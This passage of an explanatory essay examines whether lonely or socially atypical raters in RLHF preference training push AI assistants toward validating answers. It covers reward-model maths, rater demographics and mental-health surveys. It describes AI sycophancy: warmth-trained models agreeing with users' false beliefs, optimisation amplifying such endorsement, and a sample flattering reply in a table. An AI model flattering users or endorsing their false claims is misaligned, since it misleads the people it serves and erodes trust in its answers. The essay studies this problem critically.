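# Lonely and atypical raters as a possible bias in AI preference training

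## How raters' choices train a model, and what the loneliness hypothesis claims

Preference training is a stage in building an AI assistant. People called raters compare pairs of the assistant's answers, and the developer adjusts the underlying language model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Some raters are workers whom developers hire through data vendors; others are ordinary users who choose between two replies or click a thumbs-up. Developers rely on raters because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer tactful, but most people can tell which of two answers is more tactful.

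The loneliness hypothesis is the conjecture that lonely, isolated or otherwise socially unusual people do a disproportionate share of the rating, and that they have a stronger than usual preference for answers that comfort users and take their side. A model trained on their choices would then favour such answers for everybody who uses it. No known study has tested the whole hypothesis. Judging its parts requires a fairly exact understanding of how a rater's choice changes a model's behaviour.

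### From a click to a changed model

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the version that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. After its first training, a language model can only continue a text, so developers start by fine-tuning it on examples of questions with good answers, about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe. They then bring in the raters.

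To produce a comparison, a rater reads the user's message, called the prompt, and two answers to it, then picks the better one. Some interfaces also have the rater mark how much better it is. An early one at Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, had an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, though the training used only which answer the rater preferred. The rater has to choose even when both answers are wrong or both are fine, so the preferred answer isn't necessarily right.

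It also matters whether the rater wrote the prompt. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce flattery. A user choosing between two replies to his own troubles receives comfort from them that a paid worker judging replies to a stranger's troubles does not.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second language model altered so that it puts out a single number for any prompt and answer. The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

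$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable.

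Suppose 100 raters compare a gentle answer with a brisk one, and 60 choose the gentle one. A reward model that fits this pair exactly will score the gentle answer 0.41 higher, because the formula gives 60 per cent when the difference in reward is 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

The formula has no term for the rater. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert lists what the single number has to combine, including honesty, length, tone, and the rater's psychology and culture. The same gap of 0.41 can come from a mild preference that everyone shares or a strong one that a few people hold.

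Finally the developer optimises the language model itself. The model writes answers to another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this would exploit quirks of the reward model, which is only a stand-in for what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a distance-like quantity between two probability distributions, and a weight $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. The ideal solution to this trade-off has an exact form:

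$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

If the starting model gave only the gentle and the brisk answers, equally often, then with $\beta$ at 1 the trained model would give the gentle one 60 per cent of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would give the gentle one about 98 per cent of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore become nearly uniform behaviour in a model. Real training runs only approximate the ideal, so these figures are not forecasts.

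Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation. These methods use "literally the same data", as Lambert puts it, so they inherit any bias in it.

Practice has become more complicated since 2022. Companies rarely run this pipeline only once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026); they keep updating the comparisons and the reward models. Language models also now supply some of the comparisons in place of people. Lambert reports that these synthetic comparisons do about as well as human ones in academic work, but that leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. AI judges may dilute the influence of lonely raters, but they may also pass it on, since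 a judge is often a model that has itself been through preference training.

### Who counts as lonely, and what counts as validation

*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), a World Health Organization news release, describes loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between the social connections people want and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of enough connections. Research cited in *How do social networks, perception of social isolation, and loneliness affect depressive symptoms among Japanese adults?* found only weak to moderate correlations between the two. *Quality over Quantity*, a study of daily social contact, points out that some people feel lonely even though others routinely surround them, while some people with few contacts do not feel lonely. Living alone or working from home is therefore poor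 evidence that a rater is lonely. Psychologists measure loneliness with questionnaires such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which *Quality over Quantity* uses to assess chronic rather than momentary loneliness.

Isolation might matter in its own right by shaping a rater's social baseline, the amount and quality of human contact the rater is used to. Someone who hears a kind word once a week could find an ordinary polite reply generous. This effect differs from a craving for comfort and need not push ratings in the same direction, because a rater who already finds plain politeness warm has less reason to pick the effusive answer.

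On the side of the answers, three properties are easy to run together. Suppose a user writes that after a double shift they cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner an hour before it began, that the friend is now hurt, and that she is surely overreacting. An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Answer | Warm? | Validating? | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm really glad you asked about this. I do think she has a point, though. An hour's notice on a birthday would hurt most people, and a proper apology tonight could mend a lot." | Yes | No | No |
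| "Cancelling after a double shift is understandable. The short notice was inconsiderate. Apologise for that." | No | Yes, of the decision to cancel | No |
| "You did nothing wrong, and I'm so proud of you for putting yourself first! A real friend would understand. She owes you an apology." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Warmth is a friendly, caring tone, whatever the content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, measured it by how much more likely a text is to follow the words "The friend said" than "The stranger said". They then rewrote the replies in about 1,600 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, and trained five language models on them. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief.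 When two of the models were instead trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations, they mostly kept or improved their accuracy. So training a model to change only its tone can also make it agree with falsehoods more often, at least when the model learns by imitating examples, as these did. These results don't show whether raters who reward tone alone would produce the same side effect through a reward model.

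Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are right or understandable. Yu and Rau (2026) stress in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that it is not a fault in itself. They had about 1,000 participants read answers to accounts of personal and work conflicts, at five levels of validation from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and measured perceived warmth separately. Participants' trust in the assistant and their view of its competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. If preferences follow the same curve, the loneliness hypothesis is that lonely raters' preferences peak at a higher level of validation.

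Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user when the answer should have corrected or qualified what they said. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) score how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, whether true or false, and count the endorsement as sycophancy only when the stance is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) adds the condition that the model must be demonstrably able to give the right answer, and separates agreement with a false claim from praise of the user. Neither definition determines whether an answer about the birthday dinner is sycophantic, because no fact decides who is overreacting. A lonely rater's preferences seem most likely to matter on prompts like this.

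*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found three components of sycophancy in how participants perceived chatbots: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants viewed excitement favourably, obsequiousness unfavourably, and uncritical agreement as neither good nor bad in itself. A rater who prefers the third answer in the table to the second may have liked its enthusiasm or its verdict, but the training data record only which answer the rater chose.

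### The four links

With these terms in place, the hypothesis comes down to four links, all of which must hold.

1. The rater pool, meaning all the raters whose comparisons go into one training dataset, is lonelier than the target population, the people for whom the developer builds the model.
2. Lonely raters prefer validating answers more strongly than other raters do.
3. The difference survives when training averages over everyone's comparisons.
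4. Optimisation turns the resulting difference in reward into one that users can see in the model's answers.

The loneliness hypothesis requires lonely people to be overrepresented among raters compared with the model's users. The WHO estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide, so a representative sample of raters would include many lonely people, and a model meant for everyone should presumably reflect their preferences too. A companionship app's users could easily be lonelier than its raters, in which case lonely people would be underrepresented among the raters.

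The loneliness hypothesis requires that lonely raters like validation more than other raters do, which would make loneliness a moderator, a trait that changes the size of an effect. Even if the two groups choose differently, they may still want the same things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, observe that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. If lonely raters choose differently only because they read the word in the second way, the fault lies in the rating task, and the developer should fix the task before replacing any raters.

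Random quirks in raters' choices cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but a consistent bias does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about temporary strain in raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, and the same arithmetic applies to a lasting trait. The bias can affect optimisation only if it produces a reward gap between answers that the starting model would actually give. Shapira and colleagues prove that even light optimisation increases sycophancy when, among those answers, the ones that endorse a false belief earn more reward on average than the ones that correct it.

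Nobody has directly tested the whole hypothesis. The most similar proposal, by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, is also untested. They note that the preference datasets open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often a timestamp and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but usually no measure of the rater's condition. This is part of the reason for the lack of tests, because without a loneliness score attached to the comparisons, researchers can study each link in the hypothesis separately but cannot trace how lonely raters' choices affect a reward model.

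A simpler claim, that people in general like validation, predicts models that look similar. In the experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers higher for quality and trust, although those answers left them surer of being in the right and less inclined to repair the conflict. Yu and Rau's curve suggests that people like validation only up to a point. Up to that point, raters with ordinary social lives would also teach a model to flatter. Companies may also make their assistants emotionally engaging on purpose, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge.

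A sycophantic assistant is therefore not evidence that its raters were lonely. Telling the two claims apart requires comparing lonely raters with other raters. If both groups choose validating answers equally often, the general liking for validation is enough to explain the sycophancy, and replacing the lonely raters with sociable ones would leave the model just as flattering.

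## Who rates AI answers, and how lonely they are

No known study has measured loneliness among the raters who helped train a commercial AI assistant, so the evidence on the first link, that raters are lonelier than a model's users, is indirect. It comes from mental-health surveys of online workers, national surveys of gig workers, and studies of people who turn to chatbots for company. How relevant this evidence is depends on who does the rating, which has changed considerably since 2022.

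### The changing rater pool

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them partly on how well their judgments agreed with its researchers'. Four unusually lonely people would make up about a tenth of that group.

Anthropic recruited more openly the same year. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, the company hired mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It selected the most prolific US workers who held Amazon's "master" qualification, and later added freelancers from Upwork. About 68 per cent of the raters were White, roughly 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had a degree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than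 for agreement about which answers were better. Selecting for conversational skill would not remove raters with an unusual taste for comforting answers, as a test of agreement might have.

Much of the paid work now goes to people with professional experience. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees working extra hours. Mercor, which supplies such workers, puts its own workforce at about 30,000 professionals a week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article follows a content marketer who signed up with Mercor after losing her work to ChatGPT. On one project, she assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

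The most detailed statistics on raters come from Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which surveyed 914 American workers on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Scale hosts the report, and the survey covers only Outlier. Of the respondents, 58 per cent were women, 65 per cent were under 45, and 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. The report emphasises that 94 per cent had other professional or academic activities, but that figure includes stay-at-home parents, retired people and freelancers looking for a job. In the report's breakdown, about 44 per cent had no job, business or course of study outside Outlier, apart from other freelance work.

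Those people probably supply more than 44 per cent of the ratings. A rater who works 40 hours a week supplies far more than one who works four. Among the Outlier workers, 23 per cent worked 30 hours or more. If people in each band of hours in the survey worked the midpoint on average, that 23 per cent did about 45 per cent of all the work, while the 30 per cent who worked under ten hours did less than a tenth. Nearly three quarters of the respondents with full-time jobs worked fewer than 20 hours, so the long hours came mostly from people without such jobs. Anthropic's preference for prolific workers in 2022 would have tilted its pool the same way. If the busiest raters are lonely, a headcount of the workforce could understate their influence, but these figures don't show whether they are.

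Not all paid raters are well-off specialists. A survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, with little or no access to mental-health benefits. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes outsourcing firms in Kenya that employ workers to tag photographs, review text and annotate video for large technology companies. It is unclear how many of these people compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public sources rarely show how much the workers who label harmful content overlap with those who rank answers, and most reports of psychological strain concern those who label harmful content.

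Outsiders can rarely tell which of these workforces trained a particular model. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, *Decoding Alignment* found only a general statement that Anthropic works with several data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. The workers may not know whose model they are training either. On the marketer's first Mercor project, managers referred to the company only as "the client". No public preference dataset is known to record raters' loneliness.

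### Depression and anxiety among crowdworkers

Psychologists have studied Mechanical Turk workers closely because they often recruit them for experiments. The most careful estimate of how many are depressed comes from Ophir, Sisso and colleagues (2019), in *The Turker Blues*. They gave two samples of US workers, 2,692 and 2,354 people, the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening test for depression. They also included checks for carelessness, such as a minimum reading time and questions with only one plausible answer, and flagged internet addresses that suggested a bot or a worker outside the United States.

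In the first sample, 18.5 per cent of all respondents met the criterion for major depression, compared with 12.9 per cent of those who passed every check and 38.6 per cent of those with suspicious addresses. Most people without depression answer "not at all" to nearly every question on the PHQ-9, so someone who clicks at random scores near the middle of the scale and appears depressed.

In the second sample, 11.0 per cent of the attentive workers met the criterion for major depression, about three times the 3.6 per cent in a national health survey that asked 5,134 Americans the same nine questions. Ophir and colleagues give a range of 1.6 to 3.6 times. The lower end matches their 11 per cent divided by a general estimate of 7 per cent, and the upper end matches their 12.9 per cent divided by the survey's 3.6 per cent.

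In their abstract, they attribute about half of the gap to differences between the make-up of the two populations. Age, income, education and the other demographic variables together explain only about 4 per cent of the gap. The workers were younger, which should raise their rate of depression, but also better educated, which should lower it. Matching a rater pool to the population by age, sex and income would therefore barely reduce the gap. General health explains about another 4 per cent, and sleep, exercise and hours spent sitting explain more than a third. That last figure may be too high, because poor sleep is one of the nine symptoms that the PHQ-9 counts.

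Some of the gap might come from the survey methods. Interviewers for the national survey visited people at home, whereas the workers answered anonymously online, where admitting to depression may be easier. Ophir and colleagues therefore also asked about medication. Among attentive workers, 15.5 per cent had recently taken antidepressants or mood stabilisers, against 7.1 per cent in the national survey. Careless respondents did not report significantly different rates of psychiatric medication. Candour alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference in prescriptions, though people may be more candid about medication online too.

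An earlier survey, *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* (Walters, Christakis and Wright, 2018), found a similar excess. It gave 984 workers a two-question depression screen. After adjustment for sex, race, education, income and employment, they screened positive 2.26 times as often as a national sample. The ratio exceeded 3 among workers in their thirties and forties, but those aged 50 and over screened positive only 0.61 times as often as people their age nationally. A pool with more older workers could have a much smaller excess, or none. The 393 workers with the master qualification that Anthropic required did not differ significantly from the rest, apart from a slightly higher share of women, so selecting masters would probably not have removed the excess.

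Mechanical Turk workers are also less satisfied with their lives. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Are MTurk Participants as Happy as the Rest of Us?* reports a survey of 933 workers, who rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. They averaged 5.3, compared with 6.9 and 7.1 in two nationally representative samples. The researchers then reanalysed another team's data and again found an average of 5.3 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 6.8 in two other online samples. Demographic differences did not explain the gap, which was widest among people with low incomes. For comparison, Americans who say they have a disability average about 0.9 points lower on the same ladder than those who don't. Mechanical Turk workers may score lower simply because they answer surveys as part of their working day, and people tend to be less happy at work.

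Social anxiety bears more directly on social life, but the evidence that it is unusually common among online workers is weaker. Ophir and colleagues cite studies by Arditte and colleagues (2016) and Shapiro and colleagues (2013) in which about half of Mechanical Turk workers had clinical levels of social anxiety, compared with 7 or 8 per cent of the general population over a year. Online work would suit people who dread meeting others, and socially anxious people tend to prefer communicating through a computer. But Arditte and colleagues checked for careless respondents only by response time, and Ophir and colleagues warn that carelessness may have inflated the social anxiety figures, just as it inflates those for depression.

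Such figures vary widely between samples. In *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms*, Kjell, Johnsson and Sikström (2021) found that 37 per cent of 411 Mechanical Turk respondents scored above a cut-off for depression. They used the same nine questions as Ophir and colleagues, but with a looser cut-off and lighter screening. Rates were also high on Prolific, another site where people take part in research for pay. *The Relationship Between Smartphone-Recorded Environmental Audio and Symptomatology of Anxiety and Depression* reports that 37 per cent of a Canadian sample from Prolific screened positive for depression and 38 per cent for social anxiety. The researchers suggest that people with these conditions may look for work they can do at home, and that people who struggle with their mental health may be more willing to join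 a study about it. The second explanation would not apply to a job comparing chatbot answers.

Together, these surveys make it likely that crowdworkers of the kind Anthropic hired in 2022 were more depressed than the public. They are weaker evidence about today's specialists. Walters and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly a quarter of Mechanical Turk's workers are replaced every three months, so few of the people sampled in 2016 and 2018 are likely to still be there. Outlier's workers are also older than the people in those samples. Laid-off lawyers who rate legal answers for six months may well be unhappy, but nobody has measured whether they are.

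### Loneliness among platform workers

Depression and loneliness often occur together, but a rater can have one without the other. Evidence about loneliness itself comes mostly from surveys of gig workers, who find jobs through online platforms.

In *Über-Alienated*, Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2021) used two national surveys of Canadian workers from September 2019 and March 2020, each with about 2,460 respondents. Platform workers were lonelier and felt more powerless than other workers, and their greater financial strain did not fully explain the difference. The association was stronger for driving passengers than for online crowdwork, which is more like rating AI answers. An average for all platform workers would therefore probably overstate how lonely raters are.

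The British study *National survey of mental health and life satisfaction of gig workers* (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 17,722 employed and unemployed adults, of whom 429 did gig work. Gig workers had worse mental health than people in full-time or part-time jobs, and in a statistical analysis their greater loneliness and financial insecurity accounted for the difference. They had better mental health than the unemployed. The data come from the COVID-19 pandemic, when working life was unusual for almost everyone, and the category of gig work includes couriers and drivers as well as people who work at a computer.

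Neither survey shows whether lonely people take up platform work or the work makes them lonely. Ophir and colleagues consider both possibilities for depression on Mechanical Turk, and note that the work there usually involves no contact with other people. Either process would leave the pool of raters lonelier than the public. The cause matters to a developer who wants to change the pool, because recruiting different people would achieve little if months of solitary rating made them lonely too.

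Measuring raters' loneliness directly would settle the question, but no known survey has done this for the workforce of a company that sells preference data. Ophir and colleagues came close when they gave their first sample of workers a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, but they used it to validate their depression measure, not to compare the workers with the public.

Any such comparison would need to use the same questions for raters and the public. In the Health Foundation's *The missing lonely*, 13 per cent of people in a large British household survey count as lonely on indirect questions about how often they feel left out or lack companionship. On a direct question about how often they feel lonely, 9 per cent do. Using the indirect questions for raters and the direct one for the public would produce a loneliness rate 1.4 times as high for raters, even if the two groups were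 identical.

### Users who turn to a chatbot for company

Ordinary users choose whether to rate answers. Lonely people might be overrepresented among those who do because they talk to assistants more, bring up personal matters more often, or click the feedback buttons more readily.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 completed all four. In each survey, 26 to 30 per cent said they had used chatbots socially, for instance for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

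People who felt less socially connected in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next. Increased use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection on the same broad measure, but on a single question about emotional isolation, people who had increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. More than half the participants missed at least one survey, and an unmeasured change in someone's life could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

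An experiment gives firmer evidence that AI use can affect loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific, to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, using a browser extension to block them. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the restriction ended. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

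Most participants used AI mainly for productivity and hardly ever discussed relationships with it, so the effect does not seem to depend on treating a chatbot as a companion. The effect is also small, and the experiment had some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 for the others. A fifth of the participants dropped out before the final survey of the main study, including 26 per cent of the one-day group and 14 per cent of the two-week group. Neither emotional state nor broader psychological well-being changed significantly. People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more, but those who had held their accounts longer did.

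These findings suggest a possible loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and supply a growing share of the feedback, their feedback makes the chatbots more comforting, and the comfort keeps them away from other people. Folk and Dunn's data support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that using AI can displace human company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes the risk of a similar loop for companion apps, though without the feedback step. But Folk and Dunn studied social use, whereas the participants who gave up AI in the experiment had mostly used it for practical tasks. Nobody has shown that lonely users rate more answers than other users.

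Two other studies are evidence against a strong loop between chatbot use and loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or talked and whether the conversations were personal. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness. Because everyone used the chatbot, the experiment cannot rule out that use itself affects loneliness, but it gives no sign that personal conversations make people lonelier than other kinds. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

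If lonely people were much more likely to use chatbots, both users and raters would be lonelier. Lonely users could still be overrepresented in the ratings if they chat more and so rate more answers each, or if they are more likely to click a rating button. The effect would probably be greatest on personal topics. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A modest number of lonely, talkative users could supply much of the feedback on these topics while having almost no influence on how the assistant explains spreadsheets.

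### How large the excess could be

The surveys don't give a figure for raters' loneliness, but they do allow a rough calculation. Suppose that loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and that the loneliest sixth of the general population counts as lonely, in line with the WHO's estimate. If the average rater is lonelier than the average person by $g$ standard deviations, then

$$\text{lonely share of raters} = 1 - \Phi(0.97 - g)$$

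where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and 0.97 is the point that cuts off the top sixth. Real loneliness scores are lopsided, so the results are only approximate.

The depression gap can be used to choose $g$. The attentive workers in the second sample of Ophir and colleagues scored on average 0.62 standard deviations higher on the PHQ-9 than the national sample. If the workers differed from the public only in depression, and depression and loneliness correlated at 0.5, the loneliness gap would be half as large, or 0.31. The 0.5 correlation is an assumption, and platforms may also attract lonely people who are not depressed, so 0.62 is worth including as a high case.

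| Gap $g$ | Basis | Lonely share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raters are like everyone else | 17% |
| 0.10 | The effect of two weeks without AI in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues | 19% |
| 0.31 | Half the depression gap found by Ophir and colleagues | 25% |
| 0.62 | The whole of that depression gap | 36% |

A defensible estimate of the loneliness rate among raters therefore ranges from the general rate to about twice that, and none of the evidence suggests that most raters are lonely. For crowdworkers like those of 2022, a figure near the third row is a reasonable guess. For the specialists of 2025 and 2026, no direct evidence supports the lower rows. A figure nearer the top of the table is more plausible for them, because many have jobs, families or both, and because the Canadian survey found a weaker link with loneliness for online work than for driving. Some specialist pools may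 be less lonely than the public.

People who bring personal troubles to an assistant are probably lonelier than the general population, if Folk and Dunn's results hold. A group of raters of whom 25 per cent are lonely might be no lonelier than the users who send those prompts.

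## How much raters' backgrounds explain their disagreements

The second link in the hypothesis is that lonely raters prefer validating answers more strongly than other raters do. Researchers have long studied whether age, race, politics and personality affect how people judge text. Their main studies did not measure loneliness, so they provide only indirect evidence about this link, but they show how much a single rater characteristic usually affects judgments.

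### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same label. This can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each call 90 per cent of conversations safe, luck alone will make them agree on 82 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 91 per cent of the conversations, their kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

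Kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. To find out, researchers usually fit a mixed model, a kind of regression that divides the variance in the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) between the items, the raters' measured traits, each rater's remaining habits, and whatever is left over. Suppose two lonely raters and two others score the same two answers out of 100:

| Rater | Gentle answer | Brisk answer | Difference |
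|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, generous scorer | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Lonely, harsh scorer | 58 | 30 | 28 |
| Not lonely, generous scorer | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Not lonely, harsh scorer | 46 | 34 | 12 |

The scores have a mean of 50 and a variance of 184. The gentle answer's higher average accounts for 54 per cent of that variance, and the gap between generous and harsh scorers accounts for 35 per cent. Lonely raters give an average score of 52 and the other raters 48, which accounts for 2 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent comes from an interaction, in which lonely raters favour the gentle answer by 28 points and the other raters favour it by 12.

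A study that reported only how far loneliness shifts a rater's average score would put its influence at 2 per cent and miss the interaction, which is the only part that could affect the reward model. Preference training uses comparisons, so a rater who scores everything four points higher still picks the same winners. In this example, even the interaction doesn't change any choices, because all four raters choose the gentle answer. It would change them only on closer pairs, where some raters choose the brisk one.

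Most published figures measure shifts in average scores, so they give a rough idea of how much traits matter but don't measure moderation directly. A trait that explains a small percentage of the variance can still correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. For example, if a quarter of raters are lonely and loneliness explains 2 per cent of the variance, lonely raters differ from the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

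### Findings up to 2024

Early research focused on offensive language. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that raters' beliefs and identities influenced which posts they labelled toxic. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) reanalysed that team's data on 626 tweets, each rated by five or six people. The raters' demographics and attitudes explained 4.5 per cent of the variance in the ratings, while differences between the tweets explained about 57 per cent.

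Hu and Collier ran the same analysis on nine other sets of ratings, on matters such as politeness, irony and the social acceptability of people's behaviour. Rater traits explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variance. By contrast, demographics, attitudes and behaviour explained 72 per cent of the variance in how a sample of Americans voted for president in 2012. In most of the datasets, a large part of the variance was unrelated to the text or the recorded traits. Hu and Collier suggested that personality, which the datasets had not recorded, might explain some of it.

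Two datasets from this period cover conversations with AI rather than social media. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They recruited similar numbers of raters from different age and racial groups, then discarded the ratings of 19 people who had worked carelessly, which left 104 raters per conversation. A typical dataset has three to five, too few to compare groups on a single conversation.

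Which racial group agreed most internally depended on the statistic. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to converge on a single most popular answer. Neither result shows that the groups gave different ratings on average, since two groups can be equally divided about different things.

PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), is closer to real preference training. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that PRISM's 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first completed a survey about their demographics, values, use of AI and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying scores from 1 to 100. They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, rating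 two more replies at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to a rater's profile.

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so their ratings reflect differences in subject as well as taste. If lonely people wrote more about personal troubles, for example, they would be rating different kinds of replies than everyone else. DICES raters all saw the same conversations, which avoids this problem, but they judged safety rather than which answer they would like to receive. PRISM's participants also lean young, White and educated, despite the researchers' efforts to recruit widely.

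### Personality and feeling in newer studies

Sang and Stanton reported in 2022 that personality traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness, influenced how workers judged hate speech. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI, most of them borderline. They also recorded ten demographic characteristics and 21 psychological measures, including moral values and empathy. Together these explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in the scores, or 6.9 per cent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. With only 100 raters, some of that increase may be due to chance. Features of the requests themselves explained 27.3 per cent.

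The best predictors of harm scores in PluriHarms were closely related to the subject. People who had experienced more toxicity online, or who used social media more, gave higher scores. Race, income and religion had no detectable effect on average scores. Li and colleagues also tested for the kind of interaction the loneliness hypothesis depends on, in which particular traits make people more sensitive to particular kinds of request. They found several, but all were small.

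Feelings seem to depend more on the person. In *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) had 291 people in Britain report their emotional reactions to news posts on Facebook. The 47 characteristics they recorded included personality, recent mood and emotional reactivity (how easily and strongly a person's emotions are aroused). These explained 15.2 per cent of the variance in how stirred up people felt, slightly more than the posts did. Replacing the characteristics with each rater's identity in the model raised the total explained by posts and people only from 28.6 to 31.7 per cent, so the characteristics captured most of the stable differences between raters.

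This is the most favourable result for the loneliness hypothesis, but Hu and Collier asked people how a post made them feel, not whether it was well written. That task may resemble a user rating a reply to her own troubles, but it is less like a paid worker judging a reply to a stranger. The analysis also covered only emotional arousal and did not separate the contribution of mood or personality from that of age, politics and news habits.

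*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) studied something closer to the recognition of warmth. Its 543 raters, from Britain and the United States, marked which social meanings they saw in comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. One option was support, defined as emotional or practical help and companionship. The raters also completed a ten-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A comment's platform had the largest effect on the labels. Gender, age and education had modest effects, and personality correlated only weakly with the labels.

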